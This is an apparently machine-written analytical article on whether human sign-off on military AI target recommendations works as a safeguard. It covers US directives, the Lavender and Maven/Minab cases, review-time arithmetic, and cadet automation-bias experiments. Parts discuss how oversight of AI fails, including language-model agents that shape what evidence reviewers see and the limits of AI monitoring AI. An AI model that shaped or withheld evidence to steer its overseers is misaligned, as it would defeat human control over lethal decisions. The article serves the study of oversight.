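# Validity of Human Oversight of AI Recommendations in Military Decision Support

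## The human reviewer as a safeguard in military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, propose targets, assess threats and compare courses of action. Much of this software consists of AI decision-support systems, which give a human a recommendation or assessment that the human may accept or reject. The reviewer is the person who checks a recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the sign-off is the reviewer's recorded approval.

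Defence officials commonly cite human sign-off as the safeguard against wrong AI recommendations. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the American news outlet NOTUS, reports a US Defense Department official's statement that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command. But witnesses before Congress in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI in targeting shortens the time a person has to intervene (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

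### One recommendation, from sensor to sign-off

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a road at the edge of a town. An image classifier, a program trained on labelled pictures, marks a lorry under a tarpaulin as a probable rocket launcher, with a score of 0.87. Other software searches records and finds that a phone linked to an enemy unit was active within 200 metres that morning. It combines the two findings into one entry with coordinates, a label, a score and a place in a ranked list of possible targets.

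An analyst in an operations centre opens the entry, watches the clip, reads the supporting records, compares the coordinates with a list of protected sites such as hospitals, and estimates who else may be nearby. The analyst can approve the entry, reject it or send it back for more information. A legal adviser and a commander may then review it. Once the commander signs, staff assign an aircraft or an artillery battery, and the weapon that hits the lorry may contain no AI.

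The entry may be wrong because the lorry is carrying water pipes, the phone has changed hands, or the list of protected sites is two years old. A careful analyst might spot the pipes in the video, but cannot tell from the same screen that the list is out of date.

Unlike a decision support system, an autonomous weapon can, under the American definition, select and engage targets after activation with no further action by an operator. People still decide where to send it, for how long, and against what kind of object, but nobody has to look at the particular target before the strike. A semi-autonomous weapon falls between the two. It engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may find and rank candidates. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complained that people routinely confuse these categories. The confusion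 matters for decision support because most of the official rules are about weapons.

### What official texts require of the human

The main American text is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording predates the current AI boom. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026).

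The version of January 25, 2023 may soon be replaced, or may already have been. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. Tan still described the update as pending in late July, and the Senate was working from the 2023 wording that summer.

The meaning of "appropriate" is open. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive makes clear what the appropriate level is or who determines it. The US government defended this flexibility in an August 2018 white paper, arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. It also interprets human judgment over the use of force as covering broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control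 of it. A force could therefore meet the requirement without anyone examining the individual target. The official's statement to NOTUS cited the directive as maintaining that a human operator has always been in the loop. That goes further than the text, which sets out an approval procedure for weapons that engage targets without a human operator in the loop.

For decision support, the bigger difficulty is the directive's scope. The U.S. Department of Defense excluded autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Yet its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that cue possible targets to operators or prioritise selected ones, provided the operator keeps control over selection. The same ranking software could therefore fall inside the directive as a component of a missile battery and outside it on a headquarters server that sends coordinates to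 whichever unit is free. The lorry recommendation looks like the second case. That classification could be disputed, because the department's general definition of a weapon system includes related equipment as well as the weapon. But CSIS, which discusses treating the whole "kill chain" (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system, holds that this would require a new definition. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) also listed "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems" separately from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons as a possible cause of friendly fire.

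Requirements vary even among the software the directive covers. Semi-autonomous weapons must pass testing, and the services must certify that operators have been trained, but these weapons do not go through the senior review. In that review, officials verify before fielding that tests or other demonstrations have shown that the interface, doctrine and training allow appropriate human judgment. This is the closest thing in the directive to a test of the human, and it applies mainly to weapons that may operate without a person checking each target.

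Broader texts do cover decision support, but in more general language. The department's AI ethical principles of February 2020 require personnel to exercise appropriate judgment and care in using any AI capability. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, compares the allied equivalents. The British defence ministry's rules call for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. Both texts apply to defence AI in general, including a target list on a server. None of these phrases comes with a numerical threshold or a method for deciding whether a given arrangement meets it.

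American legislators have tried to add detail. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the "appropriate levels" requirement into law for autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists what the committee wanted from covered systems, including:

- supervision by human operators, with a means of intervening or terminating;
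- adequate monitoring data for the people in control;
- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The draft would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. The records and the repository are probably the most useful parts for evaluating reviewers, since they would preserve material for checking a sign-off later. But the draft sets no standard for how often a reviewer must catch an error.

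The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the only one of the international texts that directly names automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. The United States launched the declaration, a set of non-binding commitments, in February 2023 and revised it that November. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, make judgments that fit the context, and mitigate the risk of automation bias. When the State Department presented the declaration, it counted decision-support systems among the military uses of AI, so this provision covers analysts who use them. The provision does not require states to check whether the training worked.

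Talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, have produced less. In 2019, states endorsed guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported that diplomats from the 128 states parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument at the November 2026 review conference. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, attributed the final compromise to Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate". States will instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status remain unsettled. The talks concern autonomous weapons, so unless states widen their scope, an eventual agreement could exclude systems that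 recommend targets but require a person's approval.

### Three meanings of "in the loop"

None of these wordings specifies how well the human must perform. Most concern the opportunity to judge, which is only part of what a safeguard needs. The phrase "a human is in the loop" blurs this distinction because it can mean that the reviewer has the authority to refuse a recommendation, can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one, or refuses the recommendations they recognize as wrong.

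Authority is the easiest of these to verify. Orders, job descriptions and the software show whether the analyst may reject an entry and whether someone else can overrule that rejection. An inspector could check most of this quickly, without observing any decisions.

A reviewer's ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones depends on the information they receive and on the time and training they have to use it. An analyst who has full authority but sees only the label "rocket launcher, 0.87" has no basis for refusing one entry rather than another. Adding the video helps the analyst recognize water pipes mislabeled as a rocket launcher. Detecting an error caused by an outdated list of protected sites requires a separate source of information, and a more senior reviewer with the same screen would do no better without one.

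A human reviewer can fail as a safeguard even when they have the knowledge and authority to reject a recommendation, because they may not act on their doubts. An analyst may doubt the software's identification of an object under a tarpaulin and still approve it because the software has been right all week, because forty recommendations are waiting, or because only rejections require a written explanation.

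Losses at each stage of review compound. Suppose a reviewer notices something amiss in 75% of wrong recommendations and rejects 80% of those. Leaving aside rejections made by luck, the reviewer rejects 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of the wrong recommendations. If a superior then overrules one in ten of these rejections, review stops only 54%. Each loss needs a different repair, such as better imagery for an analyst who cannot see the error or a firm written right to refuse for one whose commander reverses the rejections.

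### Detection rate and false-rejection rate

The 60% in that example is the reviewer's detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects. Statisticians call it sensitivity. A reviewer could reach 100% by rejecting every recommendation, so an assessment also needs the false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects. This rate equals one minus specificity.

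Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. "Wrong" here means that a person who knew all the facts would refuse the recommendation. This is stricter than asking whether the reviewer behaved lawfully, because the law of armed conflict judges a decision on the information reasonably available at the time. A reviewer with a detection rate of 60% and a false-rejection rate of 5% produces these results:

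| | Correct recommendations | Wrong recommendations | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer approves | 855 | 40 | 895 |
| Reviewer rejects | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 60/100 and the false-rejection rate is 45/900. Before review, 10% of the recommendations were wrong. Among those the reviewer approved, 40 of 895 were, or about 4.5%. In general, if *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-rejection rate, the share of errors left among the approved recommendations is

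*p*(1 − *D*) / [*p*(1 − *D*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*)].

When the detection rate *D* equals the false-rejection rate *F*, the expression reduces to *p*, the proportion of errors before review. A reviewer who rejects a tenth of all entries at random therefore leaves that proportion unchanged, although the steady refusals may look like independent judgment. Review improves the list only if *D* exceeds *F*.

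Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two rates because it can be nearly the same for reviewers who stop very different numbers of wrong recommendations. The reviewer in the table stops 60 wrong recommendations and gives the right verdict in 915 cases out of 1,000, or 91.5%. A reviewer who approves everything stops none and is still right in 900, or 90%.

The rarity of errors also affects how refusals look, including to the reviewers who make them. If the two rates stay the same but only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the reviewer rejects 6 wrong recommendations and about 50 correct ones, so only about one refusal in nine is justified. A commander who reads those figures might reasonably conclude that the reviewer is obstructive, although the reviewer's skill has not changed.

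The sign-off log records only the totals in the right-hand column of the table, 895 approvals and 105 rejections. Those totals are equally consistent with the reviewer described above, a reviewer who catches 96 of the 100 errors and rejects 9 correct recommendations, and one who catches 15 errors and rejects 90 correct recommendations. Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and this is often unknown in operations. It may take months to learn the truth after a strike, if it is learned at all, and a rejected recommendation may not be investigated further.

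### Reliability and validity

When the correct answers are unknown, two people can review the same entries to see whether they agree. Their agreement is evidence about reliability, the degree to which repeated or parallel judgments of the same case give the same result. It does not establish validity, the degree to which a judgment captures what it is meant to capture, which for a reviewer means separating wrong recommendations from correct ones.

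Human reviewers can be perfectly reliable without being a valid safeguard. If two reviewers approve all 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong, they agree on every verdict and would give the same verdicts again the next day. Each has a false-rejection rate of zero, but each also has a detection rate of zero, so the second reviewer catches none of the errors that the first one missed.

Two reviewers who each have the rates in the table, and whose mistakes are independent, agree on only about 87% of entries. If either reviewer can block a recommendation, together they stop 84 of the 100 wrong ones but also reject about 88 of the 900 correct ones. An organisation that ranked its review teams by agreement would place this pair below the pair that catches nothing.

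Low reliability shows that some verdicts are wrong. When two reviewers reach opposite verdicts on the same recommendation, at least one of them is mistaken, and a reviewer whose verdicts change at random from day to day cannot be separating good recommendations from bad. Agreement does not show that the verdicts are right, because two reviewers can also agree by making the same mistake or by deciding without examining the recommendation.

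## How much time and information reviewers have

Reviewers who approve a recommendation without examining it may not have had time to examine it. Suppose an operations centre has ten reviewers on duty at all times and receives 1,000 recommendations a day. That provides 10 × 86,400 = 864,000 seconds of reviewing time a day, or 864 seconds (a little over 14 minutes) per recommendation. If each recommendation needs two independent reviews, each review gets 432 seconds (a little over 7 minutes).

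In general, with *n* reviewers on duty who spend a share *u* of their time reviewing, *R* recommendations a day and *k* reviews for each, the time per review in seconds is

86,400 × *n* × *u* / (*R* × *k*).

The figure of 864 seconds assumes that reviewers never take a break, hand over a shift or answer the phone, and that recommendations arrive evenly through the day. Relaxing either assumption shortens the time:

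| Ten reviewers on duty, 1,000 recommendations a day | One review each | Two reviews each |
|---|---:|---:|
| All time spent reviewing, even arrivals | 864 s | 432 s |
| 80% of time spent reviewing, even arrivals | 691 s | 346 s |
| All time spent reviewing, during a four-hour peak that brings half the day's recommendations | 288 s | 144 s |

For the lorry under the tarpaulin, an analyst might need three minutes for the video, four for the supporting records, two to compare the coordinates with the list of protected sites and four to estimate who else is nearby. The total is 13 minutes, or 780 seconds, which fits into 864 seconds but not into 691.

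Adding a second reviewer can therefore reduce the share of errors caught if the two reviewers split the same total time. If one reviewer with 864 seconds catches 80% of the errors that the evidence could reveal, two independent reviewers with 432 seconds each must each catch at least 55% to match that, since 1 − 0.45² is about 0.80.

Extra time does not help reviewers catch errors that do not show on their screens, such as the outdated list of protected sites. If 30% of wrong recommendations result from such errors, reviewers cannot catch more than 70% of all wrong recommendations except by luck, however long they look.

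### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known figure for actual review time comes from the war in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as an AI program that marked as many as 37,000 suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad for possible air strikes. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The officers said that in the early weeks the army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence behind a marking, although it knew that roughly 10% of the markings were errors.

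A check of that kind would catch a woman the program had marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to either group. If the 10% figure held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 markings would be wrong, and the check would miss every man marked by mistake.

Ten reviewers on duty could spend 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 entries in less than 21 hours. At 864 seconds each, the list would take them 37 days. But a lack of time may not explain the 20-second reviews. The officer quoted by UPI (2024) spoke of handling "dozens" of targets a day, and even 60 targets at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes, so there was time for longer reviews unless other duties filled the shift. In Fortune's (2024) summary, the officers attributed the short reviews partly to the length of the list and partly to how little most people on it mattered to the army. That explanation sounds more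 like a decision about how much effort a junior suspect deserved than a lack of time.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In its reply to the Guardian, which also published the officers' testimony, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. A military spokesman quoted by UPI added that an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target.

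These statements describe the rules, while the officers were describing practice, so both accounts could be accurate. A target could receive both required approvals after two 20-second reviews. The reply gives no figure for how long analysts spend on a target or how many they reject.

Others have questioned how much the testimony can support. Fortune noted that it could not verify the unnamed sources. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) contrasts the testimony with the view of two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, that tools like Lavender contribute only at "a very preliminary" stage and that more careful vetting follows. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA's allegation of a system*, a partisan opinion piece about a later documentary with 24 insiders, objected that intelligence officers see only part of the process and that an operational commander makes the final decision. This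 objection is fair, since a 20-second check at an early stage would matter less if the later stages were thorough. But none of these critics offers a different figure for review time, and a commander who receives an entry from an analyst may assume that the analyst has already checked it.

Expert opinion has also shifted. Early in the war, an analyst at RUSI, a London defence think tank, doubted reports about the Gospel, a separate Israeli system said to generate locations to strike. The analyst thought it more likely that software found patterns and people created the targets, and stressed that military lawyers must sign off every target, even hundreds in a day. About nine months into the war, in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the same analyst acknowledged that the reporting on Lavender had challenged many earlier assumptions, and concluded that outsiders could not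 fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

According to the earlier commentary, the IDF's stated goal for the Gospel was a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and a human analyst's. This would be a demanding, independent check if the analyst worked from the intelligence before seeing the system's recommendation, but an analyst who sees it first may do little more than approve it. RUSI found no description of what happens when the two differ.

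In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argued that we learn very little from a human signature when an army can generate targets by the thousand and approve them in seconds. The essay cites the army's announcement that it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 429 a day. Ten reviewers on duty around the clock could have given each target more than half an hour, and RUSI described the Israeli targeting directorate as having hundreds of soldiers and analysts. The claim that review was hasty therefore rests on testimony that approvals took seconds. The number of strikes adds little to that claim unless we also know how many reviewers there were and how many recommendations they rejected.

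Ben Daniel adds evidence of pressure to approve targets. According to an Israeli newspaper, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked about 48 hours into the war why the air force had struck 1,500 targets rather than 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

### Maven and the Minab school

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. According to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), Maven ran Anthropic's language model Claude in the 2026 war with Iran and helped generate and prioritise targets. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

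The 1,000 strikes in a day match the volume in the illustrative operations centre, but the 864 seconds cannot be applied here because the American staffing figures are not public. The 24 hours also do not measure review time. Analysts could have reviewed the targets over several months, and planners may have approved many of them long before the first missile flew.

Long preparation is also risky because the information can go out of date. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. At least 123 children died, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). A UN mission put the total death toll at 157.

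Erfan's headline is stronger than the findings reported under it. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. It also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

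According to an earlier Bloomberg report, relayed in Russian in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Шафирко, 2026), an American intelligence analyst studying possible targets noticed years before the war that the Minab site, which the United States had listed as a military facility, had become a school. The analyst recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official database used for selecting targets, so the information never reached commanders.

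If that account is right, a person had already caught the error, but the correction was stored where later reviewers would not find it. An officer with an hour to study the entry would still have seen a military site if the screen drew only on the official database. More time would have helped only if the officer had used it to request a new satellite image or search the other tool. The reported overreliance on AI may partly explain why nobody did so, but the public accounts do not establish this.

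Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was to blame, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). In October the retired general David Petraeus said he also believed that a human made the final decision. Even if Amodei and Petraeus are right, we would know only that a person approved the strike, and not what information that person saw or how long they spent reviewing it.

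The Pentagon could answer some of this. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Lawmakers demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released them by November 26.

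### Iran Air 655

People can also make mistakes when the system's data is correct. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracking with weapons control, had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

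In 1988, Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's formal investigation, which compared the crew's reports with the system's recordings. He suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. The control room's large displays did not show altitude. Operators read it as a number on a smaller screen and had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was rising or falling. Fogarty recommended changing the display.

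The crew in effect rejected a correct output. This resembles algorithm aversion, in which people reject or discount a machine's advice when it is right, although Fogarty's explanation suggests that the crew misread the data under stress rather than distrusted Aegis. Aegis also predates modern AI by decades and did not recommend holding fire. Still, the case weakens the assumption that human overrides err on the side of caution. An analyst who wrongly rejects a proposed target usually prevents a strike, at least for a while, but disregarding correct data led the Vincennes crew to launch one.

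The case also shows that a system can contain information without presenting it in a usable form. The altitude was available throughout, but the crew had no attention to spare for finding the trend.

### A picture assembled by software

Aegis reported measurements such as altitude. Newer software increasingly also selects and interprets the evidence, and some researchers think this undermines review even when the reviewer has plenty of time. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these systems shape a decision before a human is involved, and that people have trouble verifying the recommendations under time pressure.

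*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) extends the argument to agents built on large language models, which combine such a model with memory and outside tools. Given a commander's general goal, an agent can break it into smaller tasks, decide which sensors to use, reconcile conflicting reports and draw on its earlier conclusions. The human sees a finished account after the agent has made most of the choices that determine what looks like a target.

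Davidovic compares the human reviewer to a prosecutor who receives a case file from a police officer. The officer includes the facts that suggest guilt but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor brings charges in good faith and may have read every page carefully. More time would not have helped, because the file does not mention the video.

One difficulty with this argument is that commanders have always depended on evidence that other people select. Human intelligence staff decide what goes into a briefing, and they too leave things out. If that were enough to make a commander's judgment meaningless, few commanders in any modern war would have exercised real judgment. The legal analogy suggests a remedy, since many legal systems require prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and defence lawyers can look for their own. A military reviewer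 needs a similar second way to get evidence, and enough time to use it.

Software can provide such a route. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical system that presents a ranked target list with confidence levels, sources and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians, then updates the estimate when the available munition changes. An analyst with that display may have more evidence at hand than one who had to request each report from a different office. Summers argues that Western militaries cannot preserve their present form of oversight at machine speed, and should redesign it and use the same technology to strengthen it. For the lorry, software could retrieve last week's images of the road or check whether the list of protected sites is current, and at Minab a link between two databases might have been enough.

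The reply works only if the added evidence includes reasons to doubt the recommendation. A list of sources shows what supports the entry, but may omit a report that the software judged irrelevant. A reviewer who can search the underlying intelligence directly is in a better position than one who can only click the links provided. A second analyst who forms a view before seeing the software's answer would be better still, though that would take up the time the software was meant to save.

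Davidovic's argument is stronger when an agent also controls what evidence is collected. If the agent sends the drone to watch the road but never the yard where workers loaded water pipes onto the lorry, there is no video of the pipes. Opening every raw file would not help the reviewer. They would have to suspect a gap and have the authority to send their own drone.

Using another AI system to monitor the first does not fully solve the problem either. Davidovic objects that the same questions then apply to the monitoring system, but also recommends ensembles of models and safeguards that do not depend on a language model's interpretation. These positions are compatible if the second system uses different data or follows fixed rules, such as rejecting any coordinates within a set distance of a listed hospital. Errors in the hospital list would still affect a system that followed such a rule.

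It is unclear how far the argument applies to systems already in use. Davidovic describes the use of language-model agents in this role as partly a near-future development. Public accounts of Maven establish that Claude helped with targets in Iran, but not whether it selected the evidence reviewers saw.

### What the missing logs would show

Nobody outside the armed forces concerned has the approval logs for Gaza or Iran. The public record consists of testimony, official statements, strike totals and leaks from one unfinished or unreleased inquiry. It shows that a 20-second review was possible and that at least one officer described it as normal, but not how common such reviews were or how the time varied between a junior suspect and a senior commander. It also doesn't show what share of recommendations reviewers rejected, and strike totals leave out rejected recommendations.

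A useful log would record when each reviewer opened an entry and signed it, which records they opened in between, whether they saw the software's verdict first, and what they decided. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call for logs that make the systems' outputs auditable, and the draft American defence bill would preserve the data behind target selection. If reviewers' actions were also time-stamped, an inspector could rule out some claims of careful review, for example when an analyst had signed 40 entries in ten minutes without opening any of the videos.

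Long intervals would be harder to interpret, because an analyst who keeps an entry open for 14 minutes may be studying it or may be on the phone about something else. Even a complete log would not be enough to calculate the detection rate. That requires cases with known answers, either from experiments on how people rely on AI advice or from errors planted in the reviewers' ordinary work.

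## Experiments on how military personnel respond to AI advice

In an experiment, researchers write the recommendations and know which are wrong, so they can measure how often people follow bad advice and how often they reject good advice. An approval log cannot show either rate. Few experiments have done this with soldiers, and their findings differ on whether personnel trust AI too much or too little, partly because the researchers counted differently.

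### First judgment, advice, final judgment

The most informative design has three steps. A participant looks at the evidence and records a judgment, then sees the advice, then gives a final judgment. Suppose an analyst watches the drone clip of the lorry and has to choose between "launcher" and "not a launcher". The software then gives its answer, and the analyst may keep the first judgment or change it. If the researchers know what was under the tarpaulin, every trial falls into one of four cells:

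| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment is right | Agreement: no information about reliance | Conflict: switching is over-reliance |
| First judgment is wrong | Conflict: not switching is under-reliance | Agreement: no information about reliance |

Over-reliance here means changing a correct answer to follow wrong advice, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice. These are the forms of automation bias and algorithm aversion that this design can measure.

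The two agreement cells cannot show how much an analyst relies on the software, because opposite attitudes produce the same behaviour. If an analyst has already chosen "launcher" and the software gives the same answer, the analyst will keep it whether they trust the software completely or never read its output. An over-reliance rate should therefore use only trials where the first judgment was right and the advice wrong, and an under-reliance rate only trials where the first judgment was wrong and the advice right.

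These rates connect to the detection rate *D* and the false-rejection rate *F*. Let *a* be the share of first judgments that are right, *o* the over-reliance rate and *w* the under-reliance rate. With two possible answers, and assuming that nobody abandons an answer the advice supports,

*D* = *a*(1 − *o*) and *F* = (1 − *a*)*w*.

Reviewers reject a wrong recommendation only if they first reach the right answer themselves and then keep to it. An analyst who has no automation bias, and so is never swayed by the software (*o* = 0), will still catch only 60% of wrong recommendations if they read the clips correctly only 60% of the time.

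Some studies show participants the advice from the start, without first asking for their own judgment. The researchers randomly vary the advice or its supposed source and compare the average decisions. This is closer to an operations centre, where the entry usually arrives already labelled. However, researchers can see only the average shift and cannot tell which individual decisions the advice changed.

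### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

The baseline for the military work is a civilian survey, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). It used the three-step design with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, who had to identify aircraft with the help of an AI or human adviser. As Horowitz and Kahn expected, reliance followed a curve. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

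They also argued that the public could stand in for the military on this task, since fairly junior personnel would do it and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. A later study cast some doubt on that assumption. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

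Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person identified ten aircraft under time limits of 10 or 7 seconds, with features partly obscured. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be hidden entirely. After giving a first answer, the participant received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then confirmed or changed the answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing, and randomized whether the advice was right or wrong. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice and gave no second answer.

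Kahn and colleagues limited their main comparison to AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye. Cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Rates of "algorithm aversion" were far higher and almost the same in both groups, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but just as reluctant to accept correct advice. The first conclusion holds up well, but the second is probably an artefact of how responses were counted.

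### What the cadet percentages are percentages of

The percentages are based on 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each should have produced about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 AI-advised trials, and 702 members of the public about 1,560. The reported totals are close to these estimates, so they seem to include every easy trial with AI advice, regardless of whether the advice was right or whether it contradicted the first answer.

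The paper's text describes selecting trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. This filter would have roughly halved the totals, because advice that is randomly right half the time contradicts about half of participants' first answers, regardless of their skill.

Including trials with right advice lowers the automation-bias figures, because participants could not follow wrong advice in those trials. Assuming an even split between right and wrong advice, cadets made 20 errors in about 258 wrong-advice trials (7.8%), and the public made 143 in about 796 (18.0%). Kahn and colleagues also fitted a regression model to the wrong-advice trials alone, adjusting for practice score, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. They estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). Both groups' rates are about twice the headline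 figures, and the cadets' rate is still lower than the public's.

A more serious problem is that the aversion figures almost certainly include trials in which participants already agreed with the correct advice and so had nothing to change. The count for cadets is 229, or 89% of the roughly 258 trials with correct advice. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets must have started with the wrong answer in at least 89% of those trials, even though guessing between the two options would give 50% and they had scored 77% in practice. The public's count of 718, or 90% of its trials with correct advice, has the same problem.

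A rough correction is possible if first answers in the easy rounds were as accurate as in practice, which was 77% for cadets and 52% for the public:

| Easy rounds with AI advice (estimates) | Cadets | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trials with wrong advice | 258 | 796 |
| First answer was right | 199 | 414 |
| Switched to the wrong advice (reported) | 20 | 143 |
| **Over-reliance rate** | **10%** | **35%** |
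| Trials with right advice | 258 | 796 |
| First answer was wrong | 59 | 382 |
| Kept the wrong answer | 30 | 304 |
| **Under-reliance rate** | **51%** | **80%** |

The figures in the lower half of the table are sensitive to the assumed accuracy of participants' first answers. The practice rounds had no time limit and no obscured features, but they also came before participants had much experience, so accuracy could have risen or fallen afterward. If the cadets' first answers were right 70% of the time, their under-reliance rate would be about 63%, and at 80% it would be about 44%. Even so, after the correction, under-reliance remains common among people whom the advice could have helped, but there may be a large difference between cadets and civilians despite the near-identical 45% figures.

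The same estimates imply that cadets rejected 179 of 258 wrong recommendations, a detection rate of about 69%. In most of the remaining cases, the AI did not mislead the cadet, who had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. The 8% automation bias figure excludes these cases, so subtracting it from 100% would overstate the detection rate. The public's detection rate was 34%, which is unsurprising because their practice scores were barely better than guessing.

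It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. In the regression, cadets had about 60% lower odds of following wrong advice, while AI background had almost no effect of its own. This counts somewhat against AI knowledge as the explanation, although a linear term could miss the nonlinear relationship that Horowitz and Kahn found. The groups also differed in other ways. The public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI advice familiar. The cadets were 236 volunteers, out of 529 invited, from a compulsory course at one academy.

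### Overriding more often and judging better

The civilian half of the 2026 comparison shows that a willingness to override the AI is not a reliable sign of a good reviewer. By subtraction, the public switched to right AI advice about 78 times and to wrong advice 143 times. If they had ignored the AI completely, they would have given about 65 more right answers out of 1,592, an improvement of four percentage points.

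But ignoring all the advice requires no ability to tell good advice from bad. It would have worked in the experiment because the advice was as likely to be wrong as right. If the same people kept the same habits in the field with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would switch to right advice about 88 times in 1,000 recommendations and to wrong advice about 18 times. Ignoring the AI would then give them about 70 fewer right answers.

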